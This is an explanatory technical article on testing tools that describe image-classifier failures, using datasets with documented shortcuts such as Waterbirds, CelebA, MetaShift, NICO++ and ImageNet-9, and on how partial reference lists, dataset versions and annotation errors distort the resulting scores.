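# Using datasets with known shortcuts to test automatic descriptions of model failures

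## What the test is and the terms it uses

An image classifier assigns each picture one of a fixed set of labels. It learns from pictures that people have already labelled, and it sometimes reaches high accuracy by relying on a cue that accompanies a label in those pictures but isn't part of what the label means. Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut*. Since about 2022 they have built tools that examine a trained classifier and describe its failures in words, such as "birds in front of a forest", so that a developer need not look through hundreds of misclassified photographs. A common way to test such a tool is to run it on a classifier whose training data contain a documented shortcut and check whether its output describes that shortcut.

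*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects the standard examples of shortcuts. One classifier recognised cows well on grass but failed when they stood elsewhere, because it had learned to look for the grass. Another detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

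Ordinary testing misses a model's reliance on a shortcut because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures and contain the same cue. Geirhos and colleagues showed the problem with a toy dataset in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels or by position, and all three rules do well on held-out pictures of the same kind. Only pictures that break the pattern can show which rule the network uses. In this demonstration, it used position.

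The right rule depends on what the developer wanted. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the machine learning literature and found that researchers object to correlations on four different grounds: the cue is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. All four objections apply to the metal token, but only one applies to some other cues, so two careful people can disagree about whether a classifier has a shortcut.

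### One image from Waterbirds

Waterbirds leaves little room for that disagreement because its labels depend only on the bird. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) assembled the dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A gull in front of a bamboo forest should be labelled "waterbird", since gulls are seabirds, but the bamboo points to "landbird".

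The background is this dataset's *listed attribute*, a shortcut that the dataset's creators or later papers have documented. A dataset's listed attributes make up its *reference list*, the set of correct answers used to score a tool. A *group* is all the examples with one combination of label and listed attribute. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. The gull belongs to the smallest, waterbirds on land, which has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

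*Ordinary training*, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to minimise its average error on the training data, with no correction for shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model this way. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56, and averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images. Its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. The average hides this gap because it weights each group by its share of the training data.

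Groups exist only where somebody has annotated the attribute. A *slice* needs no annotation: it is any set of images that share a feature and on which the model does worse. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, use the word "blindspot" for the same thing and define it, for a classifier $f$ and a set of images $D$, as a subset $\Psi \subset D$ that a human-understandable concept unites and for which

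$$p(f, \Psi) \ll p(f, D \setminus \Psi),$$

where $p$ is some measure of performance. Gulls on bamboo may form a slice inside the group of waterbirds on land. Birds in flight may form another that cuts across all four groups.

### Failure descriptions and the trouble with checking them

A *failure description* is a word, phrase or sentence that identifies the inputs on which a model does worse, or the cue it relies on. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact criterion for worse performance. A sentence $s$ describes a failure if $\omega^{s} < \omega^{\text{avg}} - \beta$, where $\omega^{s}$ is the model's average performance on the images that $s$ fits, $\omega^{\text{avg}}$ is its average over all images, and $\beta$ is a margin that the user picks. For example, "a bird in a bamboo forest" meets this criterion if the model's average on such images is more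 than $\beta$ below its overall average, whatever the reason.

A *description generator* is a tool that takes a trained model and a set of images and returns failure descriptions. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the better-known generators, Bias-to-Text. It uses a captioning model to caption every misclassified image of a class, and a keyword extractor to pick out the recurring words. Each word's score is its average similarity to the misclassified images minus its average similarity to the correctly classified ones, as measured by CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image. For the waterbird class, "bamboo" scored 2.85, while "species" scored close to zero because it fits both groups of images about equally well. A high-scoring word describes the images the model gets wrong, so it is the opposite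 of the cue that helped in training. The model misclassifies waterbirds pictured with bamboo because most waterbirds in the training images appeared with water.

Suppose a generator returns "bamboo" and four other phrases for a classifier that nobody has studied. Someone has to decide whether the phrases are true and whether any are missing, but nobody has a full list of what a trained classifier relies on. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues ask in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* how anyone could know that a tool has missed a slice. Plumb and colleagues add that no one can realistically check every coherent subset of a real dataset for blindspots, and that without the complete set of blindspots, the share of false findings is impossible to calculate.

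The alternatives to testing with known shortcuts are weak. Csurka and colleagues observe that earlier work mostly inspected the descriptions by eye. Measuring the model's error rate on the images that a tool returns is no better, because the tool picks out errors on purpose. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A tool that returned only the other 10% would make it look as if the model got all such pictures wrong. Giving a person an explanation of the model's decisions doesn't help much either. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three types of explanation on models that verifiably relied on a planted cue, and found them ineffective when the user did not know the cue beforehand. Methods that highlight the influential parts of an input also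 sometimes indicated a shortcut that the model did not use.

### The five steps

A dataset with a documented shortcut supplies at least one answer in advance. The test built on it runs as follows.

1. Take a dataset with a documented shortcut. For Waterbirds, the reference list contains the background.
2. Train a classifier on it, normally by ordinary training, so that nothing discourages the classifier from picking up the shortcut. If it does pick it up, it will tend to label the gull on bamboo a landbird.
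3. Give the classifier and a set of images, the gull among them, to a description generator, and withhold the reference list.
4. Compare the generator's output with the list. Here a person or a rule has to decide whether "bamboo" matches "land background".
5. Report a score, such as the share of listed attributes that the generator named.

A description that matches nothing on the list is an *unlisted finding*, whether it is true or false.

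Kim and colleagues tested Bias-to-Text this way on classifiers given ordinary training on Waterbirds. They obtained "forest", "ocean" and "bamboo", and reported that their tool can identify a known bias. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) present a tool for finding unanticipated associations in models that match pictures with text, and they cite its recovery of the Waterbirds correlation as part of the evidence that it works. They also write that nobody knows in advance all the biases such a model encodes.

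Eyuboglu and colleagues used a variant in which the evaluator creates the shortcut. They selected images from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with annotated attributes, so that eyeglasses and neckties had a correlation of 0.8. They trained a necktie detector on these images and tested it before running their generator, Domino. Among people without a tie, the detector was right 99.1% of the time overall but only 51.9% of the time for those wearing glasses. The ten images Domino ranked highest in the matching slice all showed people with glasses and no tie. Across thousands of such models, Domino missed more than 60% of the slices, though it was the best tool in the comparison. Parent and colleagues have since reported better results than a baseline adapted from Domino, but on image retrieval rather than classification.

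### Correlation, reliance and naming

The check on the necktie detector is easy to leave out because people tend to read the final score as a single claim, "the tool found the shortcut". That claim has three parts: the attribute correlates with the label in the data, the trained model relies on the attribute, and the generator names it. For the gull, correlation means that 95% of training waterbirds had water behind them, reliance means that the model would change its answer if a lake replaced the bamboo, and naming means that "bamboo" or something like it appears in the output.

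Correlation can be measured by counting annotations, while reliance is a property of a particular trained model and can be absent even when the correlation is strong. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) gives a simple example: in a dataset of digits whose colour correlates with the label, a model that sees only shades of grey cannot use the colour. The paper also reports how much accuracy varies between groups after ordinary training. The standard deviation was 12.65 percentage points on Waterbirds but 0.65 on a benchmark built from ImageNet pictures to study reliance on backgrounds, so no group in that benchmark was much worse than the others.

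The clearest measurements come from *UNMASK*, in which Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten surface patterns that correlated with the answers, had another model rewrite sentences to remove each pattern while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, made its associated label's odds about ten times higher, but neither model used it. A rewrite can change more than the targeted pattern, so the measured effects are upper bounds. Finding no effect is therefore stronger evidence that the models ignored this pattern despite its strong correlation with the label.

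Evaluations on image datasets have often not checked whether the classifier relies on the shortcut. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, note that earlier work on Waterbirds and CelebA used the co-occurrence of label and attribute "as a proxy for ground truth", which treats correlation as reliance. If a classifier happens to ignore the background, a generator that names the background gets credit for a false description, and a generator that correctly leaves it out is marked as having missed it. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by building 130 models with a known reliance. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when a chosen attribute is missing. Because this reliance was inserted deliberately, a generator that finds it may still struggle to find the kinds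 that ordinary training produces.

### Two distortions in the score

Even if all three claims hold, as they seem to for Bias-to-Text on Waterbirds, the score can mislead. This is because the reference list is usually *partial ground truth*, meaning that the shortcuts it lists are correct but it omits others that the model uses.

One consequence is that a true finding absent from the list counts as an error. If the classifier also does worse on birds in flight, and the generator returns "bamboo" and "in flight", half of a perfectly accurate output is wrong by the list. Ravuru and Srivastava's work on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, contains a real case. The dataset documents eight demographic identities whose mention correlates with toxicity. Their tool returned ten patterns. Six contained identity terms and recovered six of the eight identities. Three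 had no counterpart on the list: derogatory language, interjections and frequent use of "you". Yet the rewriting test indicated that both models used all ten, at least in combination. A scorer with only the list in hand would have marked those three as mistakes. (Derogatory language is close to what "toxic" means, so Bell and Wang's question of intent returns here: the model uses the cue, but perhaps it should.)

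The other distortion favours the generator, because naming a famous shortcut counts as a discovery. Waterbirds has been public since 2019 and was built to have a background shortcut, so a program that ignored its input and always printed "background" would pass. Real generators can come close to this in less obvious ways. Kim and colleagues criticise earlier tools for choosing words from a pre-defined vocabulary, which limits them to biases that somebody already had in mind. A generator built on a language model may have been trained on the Waterbirds papers. Kim and colleagues' own result, "bamboo", is less open to this objection. The word is more specific than the dataset's "land" annotation, and bamboo forest is one of the two kinds of land background that Sagawa and colleagues used, so the captioning model most likely got it from the pictures.

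## Waterbirds and CelebA: what is documented and what is not

Waterbirds and CelebA are two of the most popular datasets for this kind of test. Each has a reference list with one entry, the background for Waterbirds and gender for CelebA. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a paper on shortcuts in models that process both images and text, describes the two as containing "only a few spuriously correlated attributes". That is true of the shortcuts people have documented. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 200 datasets, distinguishes opacity, where a dataset's documentation is poor, from sparsity, where the information exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. Its example of sparsity is a credit dataset that many fairness papers use to study sex discrimination, although overlooked documentation shows that nobody can reliably recover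 a person's sex from it. Waterbirds mainly has an opacity problem. CelebA's problem is closer to sparsity, because its makers published 40 annotations per image and the usual test lists only one of them as a shortcut.

### Building Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset in four steps.

1. They took the photographs in CUB, a collection covering 200 bird species, which come with the species name and a pixel-level outline of each bird.
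2. They labelled 17 kinds of seabird and waterfowl, among them albatrosses, gulls, terns and mallards, as waterbirds. Every other bird became a landbird.
3. They cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests.
4. In the training set they put 95% of the birds of each label on the matching background. In the validation and test sets they put half of each label on land and half on water.

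*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) gives the resulting group sizes:

| Split | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Validation | 467 | 466 | 133 | 133 |
| Test | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 |

Sagawa and colleagues chose even backgrounds to measure performance on the rare groups more accurately. This also gives a description generator more misclassified images than a developer would normally have. Of the 266 waterbirds in the validation set, 133 are on land. With the same skew as the training data, about 13 would be. A model that is right 60% of the time on this group would misclassify about 53 birds in the even set and about five in the skewed one. A tool that looks for recurring words in the captions of misclassified images could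 do little with five captions.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds also depends on a convention. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data, while Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, count every test image equally. This matters for any definition of failure that compares a slice with the average, such as the one from Csurka and colleagues. Take a margin of 5 points and a slice on which the model is right 90% of the time. The slice is a failure against the 97.3% average that Sagawa and colleagues report for ordinary training, but not against the 93.6% of Roder and Schweighofer. (The two models differ as well, so the weighting accounts for only part of the difference between the averages.)

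The name Waterbirds also refers to several training sets. Roder and Schweighofer trained one set of models on the full data and another without the 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 74.9% for models trained on the full data and 33.4% for models trained without those birds. A description generator's score therefore means little unless the evaluator says which version the classifier was trained on.

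### Other causes of error in Waterbirds

The entry "background" covers two kinds of land and two kinds of water, but classifiers seem to learn something more specific. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) split the internal activity of trained classifiers into ten components per class and flagged those a classifier would have to add or remove to correct its mistakes. On Waterbirds, it flagged an average of 4.3 components per model. One that favoured "landbird" responded to vegetation, mostly bamboo, and one that favoured "waterbird" responded to the sea. Vegetation and sea are both background, so the entry is correct, but it doesn't settle whether a tool that finds the bamboo and misses the broadleaf forest has found the whole shortcut. Some scenes also show both land and water, which makes the annotation of individual images debatable.

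Label frequency is another cause of error. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, and *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) records this as a problem separate from the shortcut. The results of Vitry and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much error the background leaves unexplained. Their classifiers were right on 45.9% of waterbirds on land, the worst group, and on 69.1% of all waterbirds, which implies about 92% for waterbirds on water. If their overall accuracy of 82.1% counts every test image equally, accuracy was about 86% on landbirds and at least 71% on landbirds on water. A mismatched background therefore reduced accuracy much more for waterbirds than for landbirds. This probably has to do with the classifiers having seen fewer waterbirds, and only 56 of them on land. A generator that returned only "waterbirds" would identify a real pattern in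 the errors but get no credit for it.

*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that about 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong, and a corrected version exists. Most of these errors probably don't affect Waterbirds, since a gull labeled as the wrong gull species is still labeled a waterbird. So CUB's species errors make at most about 4% of Waterbirds labels wrong, and likely far fewer.

The rule that assigns species to the two labels can also be wrong, and its errors are concentrated in particular species. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bird-habitat test inspired by Waterbirds and built from CUB photographs. Its species table labels the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds, but the Green-tailed Towhee as a land bird. None of the first three is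 a waterbird. Their names all contain the letters "tern", so the cause may be a program that searched species names for that word, but this is a guess.

Terns are also on the Waterbirds list, and the dataset's files record each bird's species, so an evaluator can check for the same error in a few minutes. Three mislabeled species out of 200 would account for about 72 training images, or 1.5% of the training set but more than 6% of its waterbirds. A generator that returned "small songbirds" for the waterbird class would then be correct but would be scored as wrong against the reference list.

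Finally, the pictures look artificial. *SpurLens* (2025), which tests models that answer questions about images, cautions that such models may err on Waterbirds because the composites look unlike ordinary photographs, and not because of the background. Roder and Schweighofer ran three general-purpose models on the test images, and their worst-group accuracies were 31.5%, 38.0% and 70.6%. These models were not trained on Waterbirds or its 95% correlation, so the reference list was not written to describe their errors. However, because all four groups consist of composites, the artificial look can lower accuracy in every group but doesn't easily explain a difference between backgrounds, which *SpurLens* found in every model it tested.

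### The blond-hair task in CelebA

Each CelebA photograph has yes-or-no annotations for 40 attributes. Sagawa and colleagues made blond hair the label and gender the documented shortcut. They chose gender because they wanted an example of a model that associates a label with demographic information. Their choice doesn't rule out that a model also uses some of the other 38 attributes as shortcuts.

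The 162,770 CelebA training images fall into four groups: 71,629 women without blond hair, 66,874 men without blond hair, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, give the shares as 44%, 41%, 14% and 1%. Women make up 94% of the blond faces but 52% of the other faces. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* that only the blond label therefore has a shortcut, whereas in Waterbirds both labels do.

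The test set keeps the imbalance. Vitry and colleagues count 180 blond men in it and 9,767 women without blond hair, so each blond man accounts for more than half a percentage point of worst-group accuracy. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues obtained an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, which means their model misclassified 106 blond men. A generator that describes the listed shortcut from test errors on blond men would therefore have about 106 pictures to work from.

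### Most misclassified blond faces are women

Worst-group accuracy is a rate for one group, so it doesn't show how many errors fall outside that group. Vitry and colleagues' CelebA classifiers were right on 43.4% of blond men and 81.3% of all blond faces. The test set has about 2,660 blond faces, of which about 2,480 are women, so the classifiers must have been right on about 84% of the women. They therefore misclassified roughly 100 blond men and 400 blond women.

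In CelebA, about four in five errors on blond faces are on women, so the description "man" fits only about a fifth of them. In Waterbirds, about 350 of the roughly 400 misclassified waterbirds are on land, so "on land" fits nearly nine tenths. Blond men in CelebA still have a higher error rate than blond women. But a tool that captions all misclassified blond faces will mostly be captioning women, and a correct explanation of their errors will not match the documented shortcut unless it involves gender.

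An experiment by Ghaznavi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They built versions of both datasets in which the strength of the listed correlation ranged from 70% to 100%, and gave a classifier ordinary training on each. Weakening the correlation from 95% to 70% raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.3% to 84.4%. On CelebA it rose only from 57.2% to 62.2%, or nine more blond men classified correctly, while average accuracy stayed between 92.6% and 93.6%. The shortcut may explain part of the remaining gap on CelebA, since a 70% correlation is still substantial. It probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because weakening the correlation from 80% to 70% made no difference.

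The shape and length of the hair are one possible explanation for the rest. The components that Vitry and colleagues flagged on CelebA correlated only weakly with the gender annotation (0.16 on average, against 0.39 between the flagged components and the background annotation on Waterbirds). The most typical image patches showed hair, and the researchers judged that one component captured its shape and length but not its colour. Suppressing the flagged components raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Suppressing random components gave 45.4% on average, but the results varied so widely that the comparison is weak evidence.

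The researchers suggest that hair length is a partial stand-in for gender. Their method looks at small patches, while gender is spread over the whole face, so the method can only pick up local signs of gender, such as long hair, eyeshadow or lips. If they are right, gender is correctly listed as the shortcut, and the tool has described it in pieces. Alternatively, the classifier may use hair length directly, in which case it would also misjudge blond women with short hair. Accuracy on short-haired blond women would distinguish the two explanations, but none of CelebA's 40 attributes records hair length.

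### Extending CelebA's list with its own annotations

For many other cues the annotations do exist, so an evaluator can lengthen the list without labelling anything. Of the 38 attributes other than blond hair and gender, three should go at once: black, brown and grey hair are part of what "not blond" means, so they can't be shortcuts. For each remaining attribute $a$ and each label $y$, the evaluator computes the accuracy gap on test images,

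$$\Delta_{y,a} = \text{acc}(y, a \text{ absent}) - \text{acc}(y, a \text{ present}),$$

and adds the attribute to the list if the gap is large in either direction. This gives 70 gaps. At the usual 5% significance level, three or four of them would look real by chance, so the threshold has to be stricter.

The harder problem is that attributes correlate with gender. On the figures above, the classifiers of Vitry and colleagues did about 41 points worse on blond men than on blond women. Any attribute that is more common in one gender inherits part of that gap. If an attribute has no effect of its own, its gap in percentage points among blond faces is

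$$\Delta_{\text{blond},a} = 41 \times (m_1 - m_0),$$

where $m_1$ is the share of men among the blond faces that have the attribute and $m_0$ is their share among those that don't. Suppose, to use round numbers, that 80% of the blond women in the test set wear lipstick and none of the men do. Men then make up 27% of the blond faces without lipstick, 180 out of 676. The model does 11 points worse on faces without lipstick, even if lips have no influence on its answer.

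An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues shows how well lipstick can stand in for gender. They trained a model to minimise its loss on the worst group, which requires someone to define the groups. With groups based on gender, worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training under the same settings. They then replaced gender with lipstick and four attributes they regarded as irrelevant: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was still 78.9%, so lipstick and the four others recovered 41 of the 49 points gained with gender. This shows that dividing the faces by lipstick separates much the same people as dividing them by gender, but not that an ordinary classifier looks at lips.

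With the longer list, some descriptions would change from wrong to right:

| Description of misclassified blond faces | List with gender only | List extended with CelebA's annotations |
|---|---|---|
| "men" | right | right |
| "no lipstick" | wrong | right, probably as a stand-in for gender |
| "no eyeshadow" | wrong | right, if heavy make-up has a gap and counts as a match |
| "older people" or "hats" | wrong | right, if the age or hat annotation has a gap of its own |
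| "short hair" | wrong | still wrong, because no annotation covers length |

Whether "no lipstick" should get credit depends on what the score is for. The description works for finding images on which the model fails, but it may be wrong about which cue the model uses, and it would get credit under the longer list either way.

Computing the gaps separately for women and men removes the part that comes from gender. This is practical for women, because an attribute that one blond woman in ten has still leaves about 250 test images, enough to measure accuracy to within a few points. The same frequency among the 180 blond men leaves 18 images, which gives a standard error of about 12 points. The list can therefore grow for women but hardly at all for men, the group on which the model does worst. Separating by gender also doesn't distinguish attributes that occur together within one gender, as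 lipstick and heavy make-up presumably do. For that, an evaluator needs pictures in which one changes and the other stays the same.

### Annotation errors and what they do to a list

All of this assumes that the annotations are correct, and many of CelebA's are not. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people assign the attributes independently. The two agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes, and their agreement on high cheekbones, pointed noses and oval faces was essentially random. The researchers also compared CelebA's own annotations across 5,068 duplicate faces. Depending on the attribute, 10 to 860 of these (0.2% to 17%) had contradictory values.

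CelebA's annotations can be wrong even when the attribute is clear. Annotators can agree on whether a man has a beard more than 95% of the time, yet Wu and colleagues estimated that up to 40% of the faces marked as bearded in CelebA have no beard. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) found the same problem in the beard annotation. A careful review of 100 random images, using a subset of the attributes, found 15 mislabelled, which would be about 30,000 across the full dataset. With so small a sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 47,000.

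Errors in an attribute shrink its gap. Let $e_1$ be the share of wrong annotations among faces marked as having the attribute and $e_0$ the share among faces marked as lacking it. If the errors are unrelated to how well the model does, then

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (1 - e_1 - e_0)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

Wu and colleagues estimated these shares at about 20% and 2% for the attribute "mouth slightly open", so a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 7.8. For beards, the measured gap is at most 0.6 times the true one. For an attribute with random annotations, such as oval face, the two shares add up to about one, and the measured gap is close to zero whatever the true gap is. Such an attribute can never be included on the list, so a generator that correctly returned it would always be penalized.

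Errors in the label, by contrast, make correct predictions count as failures, and small groups are affected most. If annotators had wrongly marked one in a hundred of the men without blond hair as blond, about 670 of the 1,387 images in the group of blond men would be mistakes, nearly half. A classifier that called those men "not blond" would be right but would be scored as wrong. A generator that described these supposed failures as "men with brown hair" would describe the images accurately, but it would have found an annotation problem rather than a shortcut.

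Ghaznavi and colleagues mention seeing wrong labels in CelebA, which may be one reason accuracy on blond men reached only 62% in their experiment. One person can check this for the test set in an afternoon by looking through its 180 photographs of blond men.

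## MetaShift, NICO++, ImageNet background sets and chest X-rays

The lists of known shortcuts for Waterbirds and CelebA each have one entry, chosen by the researchers who set up the task. Other datasets' lists came from tags that annotators had already attached to photographs, from search phrases, from edits to existing pictures, from hospital treatment, or from a flaw noticed years after release. The origin of a list matters to an evaluator because it largely determines which shortcuts are missing.

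### Cats indoors and dogs outdoors

Visual Genome contains more than 100,000 photographs, each tagged with the objects in it. For each class, such as "cat", *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) makes a subset of these photographs for every tag that occurs with the class ("cat with sink", "cat with fence") and drops the very small subsets. This gives 12,868 subsets across 410 classes. The tags cover 1,702 objects, 37 general contexts such as "indoor" or "snow", and 114 attributes such as colour and material. The contexts came with the annotations, so nobody had to look for shortcuts.

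The usual test uses only two of these contexts. Cats in the collection are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, so a classifier can tell many of them apart by the setting. Liang and Zou trained models on 1,700 photographs and varied the share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs:

| Outdoor cats and indoor dogs in training | Number of images | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
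| 12% | 204 | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| 6% | 102 | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| 1% | 17 | 75.9% | 56.2% |

The balanced test set has 576 images, or 144 per group, so the difference between 71.5% and 70.1% within one group is two images. Only the 1% setting clearly lowered accuracy. The baseline's training data is also less skewed than in ordinary training, because the software that Liang and Zou used implicitly oversamples images from under-represented domains.

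Yang and colleagues use a version of MetaShift with 2,276 training images, whose smallest group has 196. Any two groups together make up at least 17% of the images, a milder skew than in any of Liang and Zou's settings. This version is probably a poor starting point for an evaluator who wants the classifier to pick up the shortcut.

The reference list has one entry, indoors or outdoors, so "dogs indoors" and "cats outdoors" are clearly right. "Dogs on a sofa" is less clear. Liang and Zou define a measure that helps, the overlap between two subsets $X$ and $Y$ of the same class:

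$$\text{overlap}(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}.$$

Suppose 50 dog photographs have a sofa tag and 48 of those also have the indoor tag. The overlap is 48/50 = 0.96, so "sofa" describes part of the listed attribute, indoor, but the overlap doesn't measure how large a part. If 400 dog photographs have the indoor tag, a generator that returned only "sofa" has described 48 of them, or 12%.

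The name MetaShift also refers to a second cat-or-dog task with a different shortcut. Liang and Zou trained on cats with sofas and beds and tested only on dogs near shelves. The model recognised 84.4% of the test dogs when the training dogs appeared with cabinets and beds, but only 24.0% when they appeared with boats and surfboards, and it called the rest cats. All 129 test photographs contain a shelf, so a generator that compares correct with incorrect predictions will not return the word "shelf".

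This list is limited by Visual Genome's tags, which record objects, places and visible properties but not how a photograph was taken. Liang and Zou warn that the tags are also biased, for example because annotators labelled people as male by default when their gender was unclear.

### Six contexts in NICO++

For *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) worked in the opposite order, choosing the contexts first and then looking for pictures to fit. They typed phrases such as "dog sitting on grass" into search engines, downloaded more than a million images and kept the 232,400 that two annotators both accepted. The dataset has 80 categories, which share ten contexts. Each category also has ten contexts of its own, including actions, colours, camera angles and accompanying objects. The common contexts are broad, so "water" covers swimming, pools and rivers. Labels are public for six of them: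 autumn, dim lighting, grass, outdoor, rock and water.

These photographs have no built-in shortcut, so the evaluator creates one by choosing which pictures go into the training set. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, in *FACTS*, set up a task with six classes and tied each class to one context, such as birds to grass. In their 95% setting, about 95% of the pictures in a context show the class tied to it. They also made 90% and 75% settings. Each class then has five contexts that don't match, which gives 30 slices for a tool to find. If the mismatched images are spread evenly, the slices are small:

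| Setting | Training images | Mismatched images | Images per slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9,349 | about 2,340 | about 78 |
| 90% | 8,209 | about 820 | about 27 |
| 95% | 7,839 | about 390 | about 13 |

Yenamandra and colleagues scored the images in the returned slices, not the descriptions. For each of the 30 true slices, they found the returned slice with the largest share of its ten top-ranked images from that true slice, then averaged these shares. Domino scored 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA, but only 0.24 to 0.27 on the three NICO++ settings. Their own tool, FACTS, matched Domino on Waterbirds and CelebA and outperformed it only on NICO++, where it scored 0.56 to 0.62.

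A tool that returns words would have to name each mismatched context, which again raises the question of what counts as a match. Yenamandra and colleagues named some slices in the bird class with the keyword method of Kim and colleagues. The classifier was right on 21% of the images in "bird: water", 22% in "birds: sunset" and 33% in "birds: trees". Water is one of the six contexts, and sunset probably counts as dim lighting. Trees could belong to "outdoor", to "autumn" or to none of the six, though the classifier clearly does badly on that slice. The contexts also overlap, since a bird on a lake is both outdoors and in water, yet the FACTS method assumes that no image has more than one shortcut.

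As with MetaShift, the name NICO++ covers more than one test. Yang and colleagues use 60 classes and the same six contexts, but they don't tie classes to contexts. They remove every class-context combination with fewer than 75 images from the training set, to test how a model handles combinations it hasn't seen. They classify this version as having no spurious correlation, so it has no documented shortcut for a description generator to find.

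### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with no tags for the background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured the influence of backgrounds by editing the pictures. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and called the result ImageNet-9. It has 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. Using ImageNet's bounding boxes and an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings, they then made several edited versions:

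| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| No-FG | blacked out | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | covered with a strip of the background | unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a picture of the next class in the list |

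The *background gap* is the accuracy a model loses when the background stops matching the class:

$$\text{BG-gap} = \text{acc}(\text{Mixed-Same}) - \text{acc}(\text{Mixed-Rand}).$$

Both versions have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so subtracting one accuracy from the other removes most of their effect. Xiao and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, show why this matters:

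| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Both models lose about 20 points between the original pictures and Mixed-Rand, but comparing only those two versions hides a difference in how much they rely on backgrounds. The model trained on all of ImageNet loses 13.9 of those points on Mixed-Same, where the new background still fits the class, so most of its loss comes from the editing or from losing the original scene. The model trained on nine classes loses 6.4 points on Mixed-Same and another 14.3 when the background belongs to a random class. The 14.3 may slightly underestimate the effect of a mismatched background. If Mixed-Rand draws evenly from all nine classes, one picture in nine gets a suitable background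 by chance, and the loss on the mismatched pictures is 14.3 × 9/8, or about 16 points.

A gap of this kind is a single number for the whole model, with no description attached. The list contains "background", but a generator would produce something more specific, such as "insects on bare ground". Specific scenes do seem to matter. Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading backgrounds and found that some insect backgrounds made a model answer "insect" for up to 52% of objects that weren't insects. The list doesn't name these scenes, so a scorer has to decide whether any mention of a setting counts as a match.

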